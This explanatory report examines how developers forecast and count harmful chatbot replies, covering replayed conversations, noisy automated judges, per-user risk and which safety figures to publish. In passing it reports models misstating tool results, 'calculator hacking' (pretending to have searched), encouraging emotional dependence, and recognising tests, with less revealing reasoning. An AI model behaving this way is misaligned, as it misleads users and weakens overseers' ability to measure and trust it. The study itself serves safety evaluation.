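Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This high correlation mostly reflects large differences between categories that persist across models. For example, ChatGPT invents facts in hundreds of replies per 100,000 and produces extremist content in only a few. For GPT-5.4 alone, we calculate a correlation of 0.88 for the replay forecasts and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

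Williams and colleagues' own test gave a similar result. The replay was more accurate than assuming unchanged rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but it had no advantage on average. It was more accurate than rate estimates derived from Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories and on average (p = 0.047). However, they had corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the outcomes, and they say this result shouldn't count as confirmatory. The forecasts registered before the release weren't significantly more accurate than either alternative.

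The replay predicted failure rates more accurately than assuming no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with three of the other nine. But a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change, and a no-change forecast is bound to do badly on categories selected because they changed.

These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies:

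| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay correctly forecast that false statements about tools would triple. It also forecast a slight fall in replies that encourage emotional dependence, but their rate rose two and a half times. For each of the first three categories, which are the closest to the harms that worry clinicians, assuming no change would have been slightly more accurate than the replay.

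Small counts explain part of this. If the replay used all of the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, we calculate that the self-harm forecast is based on about 11 flagged replies, which gives a relative error of about 30%.

### Where the errors came from

The 21-fold miss concerned calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. If r(X → Y) is the failure rate when model X writes the next reply in conversations with model Y, and r(X) is the rate in real use, then

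r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The left-hand side is the full error of the forecast. In the first bracket, the model and the replay software are the same, so any difference comes from changes in what people wrote. In the second bracket, the model and the conversations are the same, so any difference comes from the replay environment, such as tools that work differently than in the live product.

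The replay environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. By our calculation, the environment must therefore account for at least a factor of eight in the calculator-hacking error. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the replay software and the live product's, which they say they have since fixed.

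A later replay supports this explanation. OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations and found that the median error from the environment was a factor of 1.2 (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). OpenAI also now forecasts by comparing a replay of the old model with a replay of the new one, so that constant errors in the environment cancel out. Using this method, it predicted that the rate of disallowed replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. But because it had improved the software, OpenAI could no longer fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5.

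Changes in traffic are harder to correct for. Failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although system prompt updates may explain some of that. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, which should resemble the new model's traffic more closely.

### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, and replayed conversations contain far fewer clues that they are tests than conventional tests do. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked it whether each came from real use or from a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed conversations and at least 98.9% of conventional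 tests.

The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it misbehaves. Such remarks appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of conversations from the alignment tests. On every measure, the rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

The conventional tests were mostly exam questions, programming tasks and scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour. Many were easy to recognise as tests from their format. None was a long personal conversation with a simulated user, so the comparison doesn't show how easily a model would recognise that kind of test.

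More recent models may also notice a replay more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models. These tasks involve many tool calls, and another language model made up the tools' responses, which may have made the replay easier to detect.

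Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in this replay and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. The gap remained when OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model's reasoning mentioned a test. However, a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs. The card gives no replay forecast for Astra in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI warns against treating the coding results as a direct measure of safety outside the company.

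### A version for outsiders

Outside researchers can't use ChatGPT's private logs, but they can replay public conversations. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to have their chats published. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write a new last reply for 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in ChatGPT.

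The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would fail less often 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. Hiding the reasoning from the judge raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

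The main problem with replaying real conversations to study months of use is that most of the recorded conversations are short. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report that about 67% of their WildChat sample had no more than two user messages, and that 3% consisted of a single greeting. An auditor who selected only the long conversations would have far fewer than 100,000 replies to judge. Even the full sample can miss rare failures. Sheahan and Carroll calculate that a failure must occur in about 0.003% of replies to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

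Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with 10,000 replies per model. The ranking agreed almost perfectly with the one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in simulated conversations of several turns, for the 11 models that both methods covered. Short everyday chats may therefore reveal something about how a model behaves in more demanding situations. But Sheahan and Carroll point out that ordinary faults, such as inventing facts, may also account for much of the Petri ranking. They add that their judge, an OpenAI model, may have favoured OpenAI's models.

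### The user never reacts

A replay ends after one new reply, so the user never responds to the new model. If the new model is warmer than the old one, the replay includes the warmer reply but can't show whether the user would confide more over the following weeks because of it. A replay can also overestimate the risk, because a new model that would have calmed a conversation early on has to continue from wherever the old model let it drift. Both effects matter for per-user risk, since Weilnhammer and colleagues found in their psychiatric audit that one concerning reply makes the next ones slightly worse.

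Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the method is a single-turn approximation. They report that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures. OpenAI adds that multi-turn replay may still be important for making the simulation more realistic in future.

The split of errors partly supports their answer. GPT-5.4's own conversations include people's reactions to GPT-5.4, and using those instead of GPT-5.2's conversations changed no forecast by more than a factor of about 2.5. But Williams and colleagues collected them between 7 and 21 days after the release, so nobody in the sample could have used the model for more than three weeks. The rates are also averages over all traffic, which a few people in long, troubled conversations would barely affect. Neither the experiments nor the error split measures what happens after six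 months with the same model (our inference).

### Failures rarer than the sample

OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At exactly that rate, a replay of 200,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing no failures. Someone who receives 9,000 replies in six months would have a 4.4% chance of seeing at least one failure, if the risk were equal for every reply. To keep that person's risk below 1%, the failure rate would have to be less than a quarter of the lowest rate OpenAI says it can measure (our calculations).

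The search for new kinds of failure has a higher detection threshold. Williams and colleagues found no new kind in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. They conclude that none occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, assuming their search would catch anything that appeared at least ten times. By our calculation, again assuming equal risk, a new failure just below that threshold could still affect 23% of people who receive 9,000 replies. However, the search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it.

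For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues propose stratified sampling, which they haven't yet tried. The developer would replay more of the conversations in which failures are likely and then correct for having done so. If W_s is the share of all past messages that belong to group s, n_s the number replayed from that group and k_s the number of harmful replies among them, the estimated failure rate is

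Q̂ = Σ_s W_s · k_s / n_s

Suppose 1% of messages come from conversations with signs of distress, where one reply in 10,000 is harmful, and the rate elsewhere is one in 100 million. The overall rate is then about one in a million. Replaying a million messages chosen uniformly at random would produce about one harmful reply, so the estimate of the overall rate would have a relative error of about 100%. If the developer instead took half of the million messages from conversations with signs of distress, the replay would produce about 50 harmful replies and the relative error would fall to 20% (our calculations).

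The developer would still have to replay ordinary conversations, because the signs of distress won't identify every dangerous one. In this example, a single harmful reply found in those ordinary conversations would triple the estimate, and so would a single false alarm by the judge. Stratified sampling also can't help with failures that arise only from new features, since nobody used those features in the old conversations.

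### From the average reply to one user

Even a perfect forecast of the average failure rate leaves each user's risk largely uncertain, because harmful replies cluster among certain users. The measured rate for unsafe help with self-harm is 3.7 per 100,000 replies. Among people who each receive 9,000 replies, we calculate that 28% would get at least one such reply if all faced the same risk, but no more than 1% would if all the risk fell on 1% of them.

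How a developer samples messages or conversations also determines which users the average represents. When every message is equally likely to be chosen, someone who sends 9,000 messages influences the result about 14 times as much as someone who sends 660. This method is suitable for estimating the share of replies that fail, but not the share of users affected. The GPT-5.6 card instead describes choosing conversations uniformly and regenerating the last reply in each. A 400-turn conversation then counts the same as a single question, although it gives the model 400 chances to fail. Williams and colleagues don't discuss either effect, so these are our inferences.

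OpenAI also removes account identifiers before a replay to protect users' privacy. We infer that its researchers therefore can't tell whether ten flagged replies went to ten people or to one. Anonymous account labels wouldn't be enough, because few people would appear more than once among 200,000 messages from a service with hundreds of millions of users. To estimate per-user risk, a developer would have to choose users first, then replay many messages from each person's history.

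## How can harmful replies be counted in live traffic when the judge makes mistakes?

Developers can count harmful replies in live traffic if people read the replies that an automated judge flags, along with a sample of those it passes. The judge's own count is unreliable because most flags are false alarms when harm is rare. The standard correction fails if the developer misjudges the false alarm rate by even a hundredth of a percentage point. Counting affected users is harder because false alarms build up over a long history and the developer has to link each person's conversations.

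### Why most flags are wrong when harm is rare

A judge's sensitivity, or recall, is the share of harmful replies that it flags. Its specificity is the share of harmless replies that it passes. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is harmful and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. For a million replies, we calculate:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
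| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

The judge flags about 1,090 replies, eleven times the true number of harmful ones, and its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is only 8%. A stricter threshold would usually raise the precision, but the judge would miss more harmful replies.

OpenAI describes this trade-off between precision and recall in a footnote to its 2025 estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of distress. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI didn't publish its system's precision or recall with the estimates, so outsiders can't tell how far off the estimates might be.

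### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A developer who knows both error rates can work backwards from the number of flags. Write θ for the true share of harmful replies, p for the share flagged, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. The flags consist of harmful replies that the judge caught and harmless ones that it flagged by mistake:

p = Se · θ + (1 − Sp)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the estimator that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for language-model judges:

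θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, p is 0.00109, so θ = 0.00009 / 0.899, or one in 10,000, which is the true rate. If the developer assumes a specificity of 99.89% when it is really 99.9%, the top of the fraction becomes 0.00109 − 0.0011, and the corrected rate is about −1 in 100,000, which is impossible. With an assumed specificity of 99.91%, the corrected rate is 2.1 in 10,000, more than double the true rate (our calculations).

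To measure the judge's specificity precisely enough to bring the resulting relative error in θ down to 50%, people would have to label about 500,000 harmless replies. If they labelled 500,000 random replies instead, they would find about 50 harmful ones and could estimate the rate directly, without the judge, with a relative error of 14% (our calculations).

Negative corrected rates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the judge's specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative results to zero. Readers of a safety report could easily mistake such a zero for good news, but it means only that the judge flagged no more replies than its assumed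 false alarm rate would produce.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also considers a method called PPI++, which doesn't need the two error rates. People label a random sample, and the developer adjusts the rate they find according to how the judge's flags differ between that sample and the rest of the traffic:

θ = (human rate in the sample) + λ · (judge's rate in the traffic − judge's rate in the sample)

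The developer chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. This avoids the instability, but a judge whose flags are mostly wrong adds little information. In the example, using the judge would reduce the number of human labels needed by at most about 7% (our calculation).

### False flags over one user's history

Suppose a heavy user receives 9,000 replies in six months, all of them harmless. A judge with a specificity of 99.9% will wrongly flag about nine of them. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.999^9,000, or 99.99%, so nearly every heavy user would be wrongly counted as having received a harmful reply. Among average users, who receive about 660 replies, 48% would get at least one false flag. To keep the share of falsely flagged heavy users below 1%, the judge would need a specificity of about 99.9999% (our calculations).

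Applying the Rogan–Gladen formula to users instead of replies doesn't help. The formula divides by Se + Sp − 1, which measures how well the flags separate users who received a harmful reply from those who didn't, and the correction becomes unstable when this number is small. For heavy users it would be about 0.0001 (our calculation), because the judge flags almost all of them.

The judge's errors probably aren't independent. A judge that mistakes crime fiction for real planning will flag the same novelist repeatedly. If all the false flags fell on 1% of heavy users, each of those users would get about 900 and the rest would get none (our calculation). The specificity per reply is 99.9% whether the false flags are spread out or concentrated, so a developer can't use it to work out how many harmless users the judge will flag. To measure that, the developer needs whole histories from users who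 received no harmful replies. A person also needs to review the flags, because the novelist's 900 could resemble the record of someone in serious trouble.

### Human checks of flagged and unflagged replies

Having people read the flags removes most of the false alarms. Suppose a developer picks 1,000 heavy users at random, runs the judge on every reply they received and has reviewers read every flag. If each reply has a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful, the reviewers will read about 9,800 flags and confirm a harmful reply for 56% of the users, close to the true figure of 59%. If harm were a hundred times rarer, they would read about 9,000 flags and find eight of the nine affected users (our calculations). The reviewing is tedious but affordable, and because the developer sampled users rather than individual replies, the result estimates the share of users who received a harmful reply.

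The replies that the judge passed are harder to check. In the original example, the judge passed nearly 999,000 replies, ten of which were harmful. A random check of 10,000 of these would find no harmful replies 90% of the time. By the rule of three, finding none would rule out only miss rates above about 300 per million replies, three times the true rate of all harmful replies (our calculations).

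Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, ran both kinds of check on Ash, a mental health chatbot. Four of the six authors work for its maker, Slingshot AI. A judge model searched 20,000 real sessions for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, reading each session four times. Clinicians then reviewed the flagged sessions that Ash's own safety classifier had missed and confirmed such signs in 80. Ash had offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80. The three sessions where it hadn't all involved self-harm without suicidal intent.

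Clinicians also reviewed 600 random sessions, blinded, to find out what the judge had missed. Six contained signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The judge had flagged all six, and Ash had offered crisis resources in each. The judge had also flagged five sessions that contained no such signs. But with only six cases, the 95% confidence interval for the judge's sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%. The interval for its specificity, 98.1% to 99.7%, is 160 times as wide as the 0.01-point error that made the corrected rate negative in the earlier example (our calculation).

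Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or three of 800 flagged sessions. Clinicians never saw more than half of those 800 because the safety classifier had already caught them. Among the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed, the failure rate was 3.75% (our calculation). For all 20,000 sessions, the researchers estimate between three and about 5.5 failures. The random sample alone is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.5%, or 100 failures.

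A developer can also use disagreement among the judge's readings to decide which sessions people should check. In the first half of the audit, the judge flagged 318 sessions in only one or two of its four readings, and none of these turned out to be a failure. Such checks can find near misses, but they won't reveal harm that the judge never flags.

### How well do clinicians agree?

Every figure for sensitivity or specificity depends on human labels, and experts often disagree about the same reply. OpenAI found that clinicians rating ChatGPT's replies on mental health, emotional reliance and suicide agreed 71–77% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. If each clinician rated half the replies undesirable, two of them would agree on 50% by chance, and the chance-corrected agreement would be 0.42 to 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect (our calculation).

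Three other psychiatrists agreed even less in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), where they rated 360 replies from four language models on eight factors. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the common minimum of 0.40, and was lowest for suicide and self-harm. Their average ratings differed by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, they described different clinical philosophies. One put safety first, for instance, while another put more weight on keeping the person engaged. Hiring more psychiatrists would make the average rating steadier but wouldn't settle which philosophy is right.

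Asking raters narrower questions about harm seems to make their labels more consistent. *VERA-MH* reports a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 among trained clinicians who rated simulated conversations, after its developers cut down the questions and arranged them as a flowchart. Their language-model judge agreed with the clinicians about as well. However, labels based on a narrow definition of harm miss whatever the definition doesn't cover.

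Even fairly careful reviewers can distort a count of rare harmful replies. If they wrongly confirm 5% of the 1,000 false flags in the first example, they add 50 harmless replies to the 90 that are really harmful (our calculation).

### What the judge needs to see

A judge can also be wrong because it lacks information about the user. Kempermann and colleagues had a language model, OpenAI's o3, rate the safety of each reply with and without a profile of the user. Seeing the profile lowered the score by two points for highly vulnerable users. For moderately vulnerable users, it lowered the score by about one point on health advice and hardly changed it on financial advice. For users with low vulnerability, the score without the profile was, if anything, slightly too strict. They didn't formally validate o3's ratings against human ones, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the pattern held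 for all three chatbots and both topics.

If a judge misses a larger share of the harmful replies sent to vulnerable users, correcting the count with a single sensitivity figure will hide the difference. Suppose 80 of 100 harmful replies go to vulnerable users, and the judge catches half of those and 90% of the rest, or 58 in total. Even if the judge flags no harmless replies, a developer who assumes a sensitivity of 90% for everyone will estimate 64 harmful replies overall instead of 100, and 44 to vulnerable users instead of 80 (our calculations).

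The judge also needs the earlier conversations. One Ash user invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of risk, and the safety classifier didn't flag later messages that contained only the code. Earlier or later sessions can also change the verdict on the chatbot. In one of Ash's three failures, the user had received crisis resources a week earlier and received them again three days later.

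A judge that sees the whole conversation also needs somewhere to record the problems it detects. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their own company's food-ordering chatbot. In 100 test conversations, its automatic quality check reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as losing track of the customer's basket. Yet the judge had written a note about a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220 conversations. Its scoring form had no category for most of these problems, and the quality check ignored the scores anyway. The Rogan–Gladen formula can't recover the true rate from zero flags. A chatbot judge without a category for growing dependence would have the same difficulty.

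A judge that reads a user's entire history could give one verdict per user instead of 9,000 verdicts on single replies. If its specificity for whole histories were 99.9%, it would falsely flag one in 1,000 users who received no harmful replies. But it might miss a single harmful reply in such a long text, so the developer would have to measure its sensitivity on histories of that length (our inference). In OpenAI's deployment simulation, by contrast, Williams and colleagues had judges label only the last reply in each conversation.

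### Disempowerment in 1.5 million Claude conversations

The largest published count of slow harm in real traffic comes from Anthropic. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1,499,397 conversations from Claude.ai, sampled at random between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, replace their value judgments or lead them to act against their own values. They labelled the conversations as follows:

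1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. This left 110,233.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three kinds of distortion. It also rated four factors that might make distortion more likely, including the user's vulnerability and attachment to the chatbot.
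3. If the potential was moderate or severe, Opus 4.5 looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs, as when Claude confirms a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Anthropic's summary of the study gives approximate rates for the other levels:

| Potential for distorted | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
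| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Sharma and colleagues found signs that users' beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048% of conversations, and their actions in 0.018%. They consider these rates a likely lower bound, because people who regret following the chatbot's advice may never return to say so. Complaints wouldn't make up for these missing reports, since in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

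The base-rate problem applies here too. To validate the labels, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. That agreement is respectable, but it can't confirm a rate below one in 1,000. Opus 4.5 gave the severe label for distorted beliefs to about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those that passed the filter. If it wrongly gave that label to 1% of the conversations that passed, errors could account for all of them, and 50 conversations are too few to rule this out (our calculations). The filter can also make the count too low. In a separate test, it removed about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe potential. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading the results as high-precision estimates.

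The rates also reveal little about how many people are affected, because the researchers examined each conversation in isolation. Suppose every user has 900 conversations in six months. If the conversations with severe potential for distorted beliefs were spread evenly across users, about half of users would have at least one. If they all came from the same 1% of users, each of those users would have about 68 (our calculations). A false belief that develops over twenty separate chats might not look severe in any of them. The paper attributes its use of single transcripts to privacy restrictions, and Anthropic says that studying each user's conversations together could help it build safeguards against sustained patterns.

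### Counting affected users without exposing them

Outsiders can't supply the missing totals. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found no public source with complete data on how many conversations each year involve a chatbot encouraging self-harm among US users, or failing to discourage it. Its analysis of an incident database gave a count of between 10,014 and 110,025 harms for 2025. Removing duplicates and reports that combined many cases reduced that count to four.

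A chatbot company has its users' conversations, but a complete history reveals far more about a person than one chat. It can include an illness, a divorce and an employer's name, and removing such details would also remove what a judge needs to assess the risk. Sharma and colleagues used *Clio* (2024), a system in which language models remove identifying information and the results include only patterns shared by enough conversations. This protects people well if the models remove the right details.

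Differential privacy instead guarantees mathematically that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, so a small ε means strong protection. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built such a system for chatbot conversations in *Urania*. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used it to study 2.1 million Gemini conversations about images without anyone reading a prompt. The study's ε was at most 0.04, which limits the change in any result's probability to about 4%.

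The stated guarantee covers individual conversations, so it weakens for people who have many. By our calculation, the general rule for groups of records allows a factor of e^36 for someone with 900 conversations, which is no protection in practice. A per-user total should therefore treat a person's whole history as one record.

Counts of affected users suit this approach well. A program inside the company could link each person's conversations under a random code, record only whether that person had received a harmful reply, and publish the total with random noise added. Each person can change the total by at most one, so with ε = 0.1 the standard method adds noise of about 14 users, which hardly matters if 1,000 out of 100,000 users are affected. Because one person could receive up to 9,000 harmful replies, a count of replies would need noise of about 127,000 (our calculations).

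The noise protects only what the company publishes. Someone still has to store and link the conversations, and six months of text may no longer exist, since Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude.ai conversations for a limited time. A developer could judge each reply as it appears, keep a running result for each account and delete the text on schedule. But reviewers couldn't check flags after the text was deleted, and without those checks nearly every heavy user would count as affected.

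A smaller group of users could instead agree to let reviewers read their full histories. A thousand heavy users would be enough for the audit described earlier, and their confirmed labels would show how often the automatic count is wrong. People who are hiding a crisis may be the least likely to volunteer, so the developer would need to compare the volunteers' flag rates with everyone else's. It can do this using only noisy totals.

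## Which safety figures should a deployer report?

A deployer, a company that runs a chatbot for the public, should report the share of its users who received at least one harmful reply in a stated period and the share who received several, with separate figures for heavy users and for vulnerable groups. A rate per million replies is also useful, but two services with the same rate can expose their users to very different risks. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly publish pass rates on difficult test prompts. California will soon require a yearly count of crisis referrals, which doesn't measure how often a chatbot fails.

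### Eight candidate figures

Suppose a service has N users in a period. User u receives n_u replies, of which K_u are harmful by a stated judge's definition. Let A be the number of users with at least one harmful reply, and let S_u be the total severity weight of user u's harmful replies.

| Figure | Formula | What it shows | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass rate | Test prompts handled acceptably / all test prompts | Whether the model fails on known difficult requests | Rare failures, long histories and amount of use |
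| Harmful replies per million | 1,000,000 × ΣK_u / Σn_u | How often the service fails overall | Who receives the harmful replies |
| Share of users affected | A / N | How many people receive at least one | Whether they receive one or fifty |
| Harmful replies per affected user | ΣK_u / A | Whether failures repeat for the same people | How many people are affected |
| Risk at the 99th percentile of exposure | Share with K_u ≥ 1 among users near the 99th percentile of n_u | The risk that comes with heavy use | Differences between heavy users |
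| Risk within a vulnerable group | Affected users in the group / all users in the group | The risk to people whom a harmful reply could hurt most | Vulnerable people whom the company hasn't identified |
| Severity-weighted loss | ΣS_u / N | Whether failures are grave or minor | How the loss is spread across users |
| Conditional value at risk | Average S_u among the worst-off users | How bad things get for those users | Everyone else |

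Conditional value at risk comes from finance, where it measures the average loss in the worst cases. For a chatbot, the company would rank its users by S_u and average the top m:

CVaR = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_m) / m

With 100,000 users and a tail of 0.1%, m, the number of users in the tail, is 100. The simpler "value at risk" gives only the loss at the edge of the tail, so it stays the same no matter how large the losses beyond that edge are.

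The last two figures depend on severity weights, which someone has to choose. If a reply that flatters a delusion has a weight of 1 and a reply that describes a suicide method has a weight of 10, ten flattering replies count as much as one that describes a method. If the method reply has a weight of 100 instead, it counts as much as a hundred flattering replies. Two companies that choose different weights could therefore rank the same two models in opposite orders.

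A company can avoid choosing weights by reporting each type of harm separately. An average over several types can be misleading, as *SAFE-Teen*'s results show. With the teen-aware prompt, the overall failure rate was 24.9%, but Mock and colleagues found that in conversations where self-harm came up, the rate of failing to respond to it stayed close to 75%.

### Two services with the same rate

Take two invented services, Birch and Cedar. Each has 100,000 users over 180 days. Of these, 98,000 are light users who receive 500 replies each, and 2,000 are heavy users who receive 9,000 each. Both services therefore send 67 million replies, of which 670 are harmful. At Birch, every reply carries the same risk. At Cedar, all the risk falls equally on 200 heavy users who are in a mental health crisis. Birch also has 200 such users, but they face the same risk per reply as everyone else. Every harmful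 reply has a severity weight of 1, and both models pass 99% of the same test prompts. We calculate:

| Figure | Birch | Cedar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass rate | 99% | 99% |
| Harmful replies per million | 10 | 10 |
| Share of users affected | 0.66% | 0.19% |
| Harmful replies per affected user | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Risk at the 99th percentile of exposure | 8.6% | 9.6% |
| Risk among users in crisis | 8.6% | 96% |
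| Severity-weighted loss per 1,000 users | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Average loss among the worst-off 1% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Average loss among the worst-off 0.1% | 1.1 | 4.8 |

Cedar gives a harmful reply to nearly every user in crisis, yet it looks more than three times as safe as Birch when judged by the share of all users affected. The risk at the 99th percentile of exposure is almost the same for Cedar and Birch, because Cedar's figure averages the risk to 200 endangered heavy users with that of 1,800 others who face none.

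Conditional value at risk distinguishes the two services only if the tail is narrow enough. Fewer than 1% of users are affected at either service, so at each one the worst-off 1% of users receive all 670 harmful replies, an average of 0.67 across 1,000 users. With a tail of 0.1%, one service's figure is more than four times the other's.

The risk among users in crisis gives the clearest contrast, but the company has to know which users those are. If Cedar's detection system wrongly put all 2,000 heavy users in the crisis group, the reported risk would fall from 96% to 9.6%. By contrast, the company can count harmful replies per affected user without knowing why those users receive them.

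### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports some results per prompt and others per conversation. For single harmful requests, in 16 policy areas and seven languages, it gives the share of prompts that received a harmless response. This was 94.67% (± 0.73%) through the developer interface without a system prompt and 99.53% (± 0.08%) with the claude.ai system prompt. For multi-turn tests, in which another Claude model plays a user designed by policy experts, it gives the share of conversations in which Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout.

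Single-turn and multi-turn tests can give very different results for the same model. On suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.30% of single requests through the developer interface, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 60% (± 14%) of multi-turn conversations. With the claude.ai system prompt, the figures were 100% and 94% (± 7%). Conversation length alone can't explain the gap, because the multi-turn tests also use different scenarios and grading rubrics.

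If those margins are 95% intervals, we calculate that about 50 independent conversations would produce them. The older Claude Fable 5 scored 100% on the claude.ai version of the multi-turn test, but Anthropic's table gives no margin for that result. Even with a failure rate of several percent, a model could complete 50 conversations without a failure.

Running more conversations helps less if many of them share a scenario. In a new test on influence operations, Anthropic generated ten conversations from each of 16 scenarios. If the intra-cluster correlation were 0.1, those 160 conversations would be about as informative as 84 independent ones (our calculation).

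Anthropic's margins are helpful, but the failure rates can't be converted into a risk for users. The grading is deliberately strict and flagged many replies that discouraged drug use because they also contained procedural detail. Anthropic ran the tests without the extra safeguards used in the product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again uses the harmless response rate, which was slightly lower than Claude Opus 5's, mainly on requests about illegal substances.

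OpenAI's main figure for GPT-6 Astra is the safe completion rate, the share of test cases in which the company's safety policies allow the model's reply and actions. The test cases come from real conversations that OpenAI's existing models didn't handle ideally, so the error rates don't represent average traffic. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its separate tests for users under 18.

One of OpenAI's security tests is closer in form to per-user risk. An automated attacker tries over several turns to get unsafe help, and the model passes only if it resists all n attempts the attacker is allowed. If each attempt independently worked with probability p, the pass rate would be (1 − p)^n, which is one minus the per-user risk. OpenAI reports the pass rate for different values of n. We suggest that a deployer draw the same curve for ordinary or vulnerable users, with n as the number of replies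 each user receives.

OpenAI's system card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (7 October 2026) includes separate tests for users under 18 and mental health tests in which simulated users try to make the model fail. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026).

Figures from real use are available as well as pre-release test results. OpenAI's 2025 estimates of distress among ChatGPT users gave both a share of weekly users and a share of messages, so a company can evidently produce both. But for the model's failures in real traffic, OpenAI gave only relative improvements. Replies that didn't fully comply with its guidelines became 65% less common in challenging mental health conversations and about 80% less common for emotional reliance. A 65% reduction could mean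 a fall from 100 to 35 per million replies, or from 100,000 to 35,000 (our calculation).

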